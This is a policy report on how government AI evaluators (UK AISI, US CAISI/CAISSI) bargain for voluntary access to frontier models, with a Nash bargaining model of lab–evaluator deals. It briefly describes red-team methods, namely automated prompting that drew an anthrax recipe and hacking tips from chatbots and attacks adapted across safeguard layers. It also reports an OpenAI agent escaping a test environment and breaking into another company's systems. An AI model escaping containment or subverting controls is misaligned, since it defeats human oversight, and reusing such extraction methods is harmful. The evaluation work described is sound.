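# Government AI evaluators' bargaining power when access to frontier models is voluntary and budgets are small

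## Who the government evaluators are and why they depend on consent

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test the most capable AI models for weak safeguards and for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and a small testing center in the US Commerce Department. Neither can block a release or order a company to hand over a model. They rely on voluntary access, which a company may grant, limit or withdraw without breaking a law. Only a few companies, known as labs, develop these models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta matter most to the early history. Private evaluators such as METR, a research institute in Berkeley, run their own tests, but they do not act for a state.

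### The two bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sits inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test leading models before and after release, brief officials in Britain and allied countries on what the models can do, and research ways to make them safer. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. AISI is the much larger of the two bodies, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

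The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is not a regulator. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a UK government paper for Parliament, states that the institute "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions" and will not designate any system as safe. It defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, not a pass/fail test. Some of these limits are scientific rather than legal. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, conceded that the science of evaluation is too weak to rule out all risks, and that some of the experiments that would give more confidence can probably run only inside the labs. A statute would therefore only partly fix the problem that AISI can find dangers but cannot certify that a system has none.

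The American counterpart is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which is also not a regulator. CAISSI's mandate is to be industry's main contact in the federal government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It coordinates with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. It must also represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a duty with no parallel in AISI's founding paper. This makes CAISSI partly an advocate for the firms whose models it tests.

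The center's current state is hard to judge from outside. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks and the company's first through a partnership with the center. Less than two weeks later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

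Both bodies have changed their names, which makes older documents confusing. The British body was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, so writers in 2024 used "AISI" for either. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025, MeriTalk reported. Its latest name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page.

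By contrast, the EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, can demand documents and access to a model under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission can fine a lab that refuses. The UK and US governments have not given their evaluators similar powers.

### What a test involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Pre-deployment testing means testing such a model before its public release, while the lab can still change the safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic released a Claude model without prior British testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* raised the practical objection that a later review can still uncover problems, but too late for the lab to fix them before launch.

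In a typical test, the lab gives the evaluator access to a version of the model, often over a connection to the lab's own computers, and specialists try to get dangerous help from it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which first ran in the New York Times, describes one such session in London. Four AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment along with a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Other tests measure ability rather than safeguards. In one, AISI sets models a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

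Evaluators send their findings to the lab, which tries to fix the weaknesses and reports back. They also share them with officials, including Britain's national security agencies, and much of the work is never made public. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards both to inform governments and to help developers make their systems more secure. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release.

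How much an evaluator can find depends on which model versions it gets, for how long, with which safeguards removed, and with what internal information. The most limited access is a chat window to the finished product. The fullest access includes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, which would let an evaluator examine the model from the inside. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a level of access between these two. The company gave both evaluators prototypes of its safeguards before launch, models that ranged from wholly unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the safeguards worked, and live scores from its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests. With an unprotected version, testers can measure what the model is able to do. They can then develop attacks on it and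 adapt them to the protected versions one layer at a time.

The Star reported that researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) do not receive information about how the labs train their models, but the institute itself claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if the access varies by lab or stays at a general level, but outsiders have no way to tell whether it does.

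### Why governments want to test for themselves

Until 2023 only the labs tested frontier models for these dangers, and they had a commercial reason to press ahead whatever the tests found. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, complained in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) that the companies were left to "mark their own homework". According to AISI's founding paper, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies, without a common standard, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results.

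In the same paper, the UK government also argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is correct, an evaluator has to know the correct answer, and states keep those answers secret. Anthropic accepts at least part of this argument. It said the government teams had deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling, which was useful in combination with their machine learning skills.

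The argument that labs need government evaluators for their secret knowledge is weaker in practice than it sounds. AISI's testers agreed not to type classified information into models that run on a lab's servers, so they use stand-ins. Irving explained to TIME that a tester can ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives detailed experimental advice on the first can do the same for the second. CAISI's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations. Secret knowledge presumably still helps testers choose a good stand-in and grade the answer. A well-staffed lab could do a fair amount of this itself, but it cannot supply a tester with no stake in the launch.

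### What the labs promised in 2023

The British arrangement is older than AISI. In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. According to TIME, he got each of them to agree to give his government access to new models before release. The following month he publicly described the commitment as "early or priority access". The two sides had negotiated that phrase but not the technical details.

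Officials asked for model weights, which the labs refused to consider handing over. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and giving them to one government would invite demands from others, democratic or not. Officials then concluded that a chat interface would be enough for the tests they had in mind, dropped the request, and admitted in private that it had been a mistake. To address the remaining worry that a lab could watch the tests on its own servers and adjust a model to pass them, the two sides compromised. The labs agreed to keep no logs of AISI's testing and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed to keep classified material out of the models. The officials came away believing that it was more important to keep the labs friendly than to press them and risk losing access altogether.

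The US government obtained its own promises in July 2023. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, seven companies agreed to test their systems internally and externally before release, partly through "independent experts", who could be private or government testers. An accompanying document, cited by the security think tank CNAS (2023), limited the commitments to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded every model then on the market.

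On 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release, a promise that people still argue about (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether any of this was binding.

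The written record is much weaker than the speech. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement on behalf of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and announced a shared objective of supporting public trust, but no company agreed to give any model to any evaluator. The governments recognized a role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models "developed within their countries", which for Britain meant mainly Google DeepMind. The statement also preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where labs deploy their models, but it creates no right of access. Amodei and Hassabis praised the new institute in the government's press release that day, but neither mentioned handing over a model.

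By spring 2024 there was a public dispute over the gap between what had been said about model access and what had been put in writing. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, cited Politico's reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with AISI before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving AISI time to test it. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement." Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American regulations. People at other labs mentioned the risk of leaking trade secrets and delaying launches. The nonprofit considered this strong evidence that labs will not keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Skeptics replied that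 the labs had not broken any specific commitment in the Bletchley statement, because it contains none.

The skeptics are right about the paper, but some informal understanding probably existed. Sunak had described an agreement from the podium, and in 2024 the companies publicly gave reasons for not testing rather than denying that they had agreed to it. OpenAI and Anthropic probably fell short of that understanding. The case against Meta is weaker, since it was not at the Downing Street meeting in May. Nobody could prove a breach because nobody had published terms, and AISI had nothing to enforce in any case.

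AISI still gained access to models, gradually. In May 2024 it published its first test results, on five models that it did not name. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* (2024) reported that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. By January 2025 TIME had counted 16 models that AISI had tested, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

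### The first American agreements

The US institute, which grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, got its terms in writing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from 29 August 2024, announced separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. These terms are far more specific than the Bletchley statement because they name the lab, the recipient and the timing, but they are no more enforceable. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memorandums as not legally binding. The American and British institutes jointly tested o1 before its release that December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Testing was still voluntary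 under the framework that the White House finalized in August 2026, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

An evaluator with no right to demand anything from AI companies has to be tactful with them. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this is hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". His government also has an economic reason for tact, because the same companies can expand or withdraw an industry that ministers hope will lift a weak economy. The gap in wealth between these companies and a public body with a budget in the tens of millions keeps growing. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

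## What the voluntary agreements give and withhold

Five labs have agreed to let the US government test their models before release, but the agreements are not public. On 5 May 2026 CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* added that the center had renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Those partnerships were the 2024 memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson called them "ongoing" and said they now "reflect updated MOUs." Meta appears in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement.

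### The May 2026 agreements, term by term

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from the May release, which is a few hundred words long. Reuters reported that the details of the announcement later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

| Term | Public | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Frontier models, including some still unreleased | Who decides which models qualify |
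| How early | Before public release, and again afterwards | How many days the center gets |
| Safeguards | Labs "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards | Whether a lab may refuse |
| Who sees results | Evaluators from several agencies can take part | Whether Congress or allied governments see anything |
| Who may publish | Nothing | Whether a lab can edit, delay or block a report |
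| If a lab stops cooperating | Nothing | Notice periods, and any consequence |

A lab could meet the only timing condition on record by handing over its model just before launch, but this would leave almost no time for tests or fixes. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers until recently often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, a private evaluator, argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a lab is using a model internally. It cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The problem arose much earlier in development than any final check. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had a stake in the conclusion,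 but the example is a good one. CAISI may be better placed than most outside testers, since it has tested some unreleased models.

The word "frequently" suggests that labs decide case by case whether to remove safeguards, and so whether testers can measure what the model can do without them.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which could be a larger concession than anything Britain obtained in 2023. On a classified government system, American testers could ask the real questions that AISI's testers replace with harmless stand-ins, without the lab watching. That would seem to require putting the model's weights on machines the lab does not control, and the release does not indicate whether any lab has agreed to this. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so other agencies probably run the classified ones. CAISI convenes national security experts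 from those agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce, which gives regular feedback on the tests.

Labs decide what to do with the findings. The release lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements but does not list a duty to fix a weakness before launch.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but the release names none of the models and gives no results. The American and British institutes published their joint test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, so the older memorandum with OpenAI must have allowed some publication. By this autumn, the center had stopped publishing its research. Without the text of the agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether the labs can veto reports or whether the government itself decided not to publish.

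A lab that stops cooperating will probably face no legal consequence. Anthropic released a Claude model in September without prior British testing, and a lab could likewise release a model without letting CAISSI test it first. The government can also reopen the terms, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI less than two years after they signed.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that opens a second route to unreleased models, through the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, observes that the order is "voluntary in form" but builds substantial machinery for review. The alert also describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, which is not quite right because CAISI had announced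 its new agreements a month earlier.

Under Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to create a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Because the tests measure only cyber capabilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone building a biological weapon would not qualify.

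The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a lab can ask the government whether a model still in development is over the threshold. If it is, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," whom the lab and the government choose together. The early release is meant to let these partners strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure before everyone else has the model. The government's access is subject to conditions that mainly protect the lab, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

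Every step depends on the lab offering its model, since the order gives the NSA no other way to examine it. The order counts the 30 days from a model's release to partners, and a model kept for internal use never reaches that point, even though Apollo places some of the worst risks in internal use.

The order's 30-day window runs before release to the trusted partners, not before public release, as Forlini (2026) described it in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The partners get the model ahead of the public, so the government could see it well over a month before ordinary users do. Thirty days is a maximum, though, and the order sets no minimum, so a lab that offered the model for two days would still be within its terms.

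The 30-day window was a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft by government officials that the White House rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The companies' fight over the length of a voluntary window suggests they expected some pressure to comply with it.

Under the last clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This reassures the labs, but it only limits how officials may read that section of the order. It does not restrict Congress or the government's other powers, such as export controls. Forlini reported that in June, the same month as the order, the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked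 with the company on their security before they became available.

The order does not mention CAISI. It mentions CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only as the channel through which the other departments consult the commerce secretary. The secretary's role was a late addition, which BGR did not find in the May draft. CAISI, industry's main contact in the government, therefore has no formal say over which models are dangerous enough for the government to ask for.

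The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the design. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its errors. This is slightly overstated, because under the order the NSA builds the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA. But the NSA makes the final determination and the tests are secret, so the worry is reasonable. The federation would add a check by federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already hold clearances and defense contracts and take no money from the developers. It concedes that this would take time and resources. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none. Getting a powerful hacking model weeks before competitors is valuable to a company,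 and at present nobody outside the process can check why one company was chosen over another.

### The framework that stayed secret

The government finished the framework roughly on time. On 3 August, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the details of the cybersecurity tests were final. The official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. Sam Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models.

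On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials in Washington. Forlini's sources described the document discussed there as the current draft, which does not fit well with the official's statement a day earlier. Either way, the companies under review read the terms and may still have been able to change them, while the White House had no plans to publish them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

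On 9 September, a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the president to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished the next day, when CBS News reported on it.

There is a decent argument for keeping part of it secret, because a published hacking benchmark would let labs train their models to the test and show hostile states what American agencies consider dangerous. That argument covers the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but not the administrative terms, such as how long the government keeps its access, whether a lab can withdraw halfway through, or who learns that a model did badly. Publishing those terms would reveal nothing about hacking. Without them, outsiders will have no agreed terms to hold a lab to if it submits a model late or pulls out, which was also the problem with the promises of 2023.

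The government began reviewing models before the framework was in place. Forlini reported that officials worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said it gave them early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Labs were evidently willing to cooperate before anyone had settled the rules, at least in the weeks after the export controls on Anthropic.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

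President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is public and deals much less with access. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the one-page document as an instruction to "police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding." Mascellino (2026), in the trade-press article *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called it "voluntary."

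The accord's signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists under its parent company, SpaceX. Meta and Nvidia are not among CAISI's announced partners, and Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four "layers" of control that each company accepted:

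1. The company monitors its models, in training and in use, for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports.

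The outside auditor checks whether the company's controls operate as intended. This doesn't involve trying to get a bioweapon recipe out of the model, and an auditor could do it well without finding out how dangerous the model is. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers reserves a role for a government evaluator. CAISSI could in principle be the "evaluator" of the third layer, but the companies have since promised to *hire* someone, which suggests a private firm.

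The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. It must also announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by then. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date.

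Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date on the list before any outsider has completed an assessment. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves. Still, anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, and the August framework offers no comparable check. The accord's vague reference to future "laws or regulations" also leaves room for stricter requirements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start," Basu reported, while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

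### What labs give private evaluators

Some labs have offered private evaluators a kind of access that no government evaluator has publicly said it has. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work in the lab with access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

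The first team came from METR. On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for the team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and said it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators and the lab itself understand about a lab's systems. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker publication rights.

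Anthropic likened the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Both work inside the company and see its documents, but their legal positions differ because bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank cannot make them leave.

Redactions may not be narrow in practice. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information," and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In return, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to state whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

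OpenAI's version is more limited. Altman also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works on site within an agreed scope. The protocols also cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

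The agreements differ a good deal in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for its staff to spend only six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviors such as deception and manipulation. Apollo also obtained what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

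In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything, and thought the four assessors were well chosen. But he noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. The accord is weak here because its third layer asks for so little that a lab can satisfy it while retreating from a stronger pledge.

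Private evaluators don't necessarily see more than CAISSI does. METR's staff can use a lab's internal tools, while CAISSI often gets models without safeguards and can test in classified settings, and no one has published enough to rank their access. The clearer difference is in what they may tell the public about the limits on their work. METR and Apollo both negotiated the right to describe those limits, so readers can discount their conclusions accordingly. Nothing in the May release indicates that CAISSI has this right or asked for it.

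Even public bodies can end up depending on the private evaluators' terms. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White declined to give the committee the full report or the omitted information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

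## A model of the bargain between lab and evaluator

How much access an evaluator gets depends largely on what each side could do, and what it would get, if they failed to agree. Economists call this a party's outside option. A worker with a second job offer, for example, can hold out for more pay. A lab's outside option is to release its model without letting the evaluator test it first, as eWeek reported Anthropic did in September 2026 when it kept Mythos 5.1 from British pre-release testing. The evaluator can then test the model after release or not test it at all.

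### What each side gains and risks

Government expertise is hardest for a lab to replace on nuclear weapons. A lab can hire virologists and hackers, but few people who may lawfully explain to it how a warhead works. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, on a classifier for nuclear misuse, and has run it on real conversations with Claude.

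Evaluators also find flaws. In 2025 CAISI (now CAISSI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). When government testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching that jailbreak.

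Some of this benefit does not require early access. CAISI appears to have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws in the released product, so OpenAI might have learned of them without giving anyone access before release. OpenAI also put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and an evaluator helps a lab only by finding problems that other testing missed.

Labs also gain credibility from cooperating. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments lists AISI and CAISI among its outside testers. OpenAI says the collaboration builds trust and increases the adoption of AI, which for a company means sales. Cooperation also gives a lab an argument against stricter law, since it can tell legislators that the testing they want already happens. Labs don't advertise this motive, but a branch of the economics of pollution assumes that firms clean up voluntarily for the same reason,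 to head off a costlier rule.

But a lab also gives up good engineers' time and risks delay, leaks and embarrassing findings. For AISI's work on biological safeguards between May and August 2025, OpenAI built custom versions of its systems, switched off account bans for the testers, showed them the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, and met them about once a week. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open at critical times and handed over documents on known weaknesses, which would help someone attack Claude if they leaked. Neither company gave a figure for what this cost. Delay could easily cost more than the staff time if a rival launches first. Bad results also go to officials, some of whom may later regulate the lab or buy from it.

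The evaluator gains the in-depth access that the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes as necessary for its work. It also needs results to show the ministers who fund it. NIST (2025) cited the labs' own blog posts as evidence that CAISI's research had led to concrete improvements, so CAISI relied on the labs for its reputation as well as for their models. In return, the evaluator mainly gives up staff time. It also risks its reputation if the public takes its testing as approval of a model that later does harm.

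### The Nash solution

Both sides may prefer many different deals to no deal, and they will disagree about which one to choose. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick one. John Nash, a mathematician then at Princeton, measured each side's gain from a zero point, which is what that side gets if the two do not cooperate. He then set three conditions for a reasonable settlement:

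1. The parties do not settle on a deal if another available deal would make both of them better off.
2. If they would choose a certain deal from a wide range, they would choose the same deal from a narrower range that still contains it.
3. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.

Gains also have no natural unit, so the answer cannot depend on the units each side uses. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains.

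In his example, Bill and Jack barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On their own scales of value, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60, and no other swap has a higher one. A deal that gave Jack almost no gain would have a small product even if Bill gained a lot.

The model measures each party's gain from a deal against its outside option, which is what it would get without one. The better a party's outside option, the less it gains from any given deal, so the terms have to move in its favor. A party that would suffer badly without a deal ends up with poor terms because even those leave it much better off.

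Nash reasoned from what a settlement ought to look like and did not model the haggling. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) gives two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because talks might break down. As the impatience or the risk of breakdown becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's. This makes Nash's solution more plausible as a prediction, but it still assumes that both parties are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. A lab knows far more than an evaluator about its own model, and it can pay its negotiators better.

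### Adding a background threat

Unlike Bill and Jack, a government can pass a law, so a lab that refuses a voluntary deal may end up worse off than if it had never been offered one. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) analyzes this situation for pollution. A regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement to cut its emissions, and if the firm refuses, a legislature may impose a mandatory cut. The firm therefore compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the mandate multiplied by the probability that it is imposed.

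*Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes on Charles Kolstad's textbook *Environmental Economics*, has an example with a cement firm. A mandatory cut costs the firm 20 per unit, but a voluntary cut costs only 10 because the firm can choose its own method. The best mandate would require a cut of 80 units, at a cost of 1,600, and there is an even chance that the legislature acts. Refusal thus costs the firm 800 on average, which is exactly what it would pay to cut 80 units voluntarily. A coin-flip threat is enough to make the firm accept the whole of the mandated cut. The regulator would take anything from 20 units upward, since below that it does better to gamble on the legislature. (The notes print different answers, but these follow from their figures.)

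The general results appear in Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a working paper. With a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. A higher chance of legislation generally increases the cut the firm agrees to, and a high enough chance may produce the ideal cut. With several firms, each may hope the others will make the cuts, which makes an agreement less likely.

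In this model an agreement always exists, but it may give the evaluator as little as two days with a chat window. The more useful result is that the depth of the deal depends on the threat, and research on pollution policy provides some evidence for this. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a study of US environmental policy, found that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary schemes are most likely to work when a strong threat accompanies them.

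### A worked example

An invented example shows how an evaluator's skill and a government's threat combine. The figures, in millions of dollars, are purely illustrative.

Let *a* stand for depth of access, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything the evaluator could ask for). Access costs the lab 10*a*². The square makes each further step more expensive than the last: a chat window is cheap to provide, and the model's weights are not. Testing benefits the lab by *b* × *a*, where *b* reflects the evaluator's skill. Refusing to deal costs the lab

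*F* = *p* × *R* + *S*

where *p* is the chance that refusal brings a mandate, *R* is what the mandate would cost the lab, and *S* is lost reputation. The evaluator's gain is simply *a*, and it gets nothing if there is no deal.

Suppose the evaluator is skilled, with *b* = 4, and refusal brings a 10 percent chance of a mandate that would cost the lab $20 million. Refusal does not harm the lab's reputation, so *F* is 2. Left to itself, the lab would choose a depth of 0.20, which maximizes its net gain, 4*a* − 10*a*², at $0.4 million. The most it would accept is 0.69, where testing has a net cost of $2 million, equal to the expected cost of refusal.

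The Nash solution lies between these, at 0.42. This depth maximizes the product of the evaluator's gain, *a*, and the lab's gain over refusing, 4*a* − 10*a*² + 2. Going slightly deeper would raise the evaluator's gain by the same percentage as it would lower the lab's. For other values of skill and threat, the Nash depth is (*b* + √(*b*² + 30*F*)) ÷ 30.

| Skill (*b*) | Cost of refusing (*F*) | Lab's own choice | Nash solution | Most the lab would accept |
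|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

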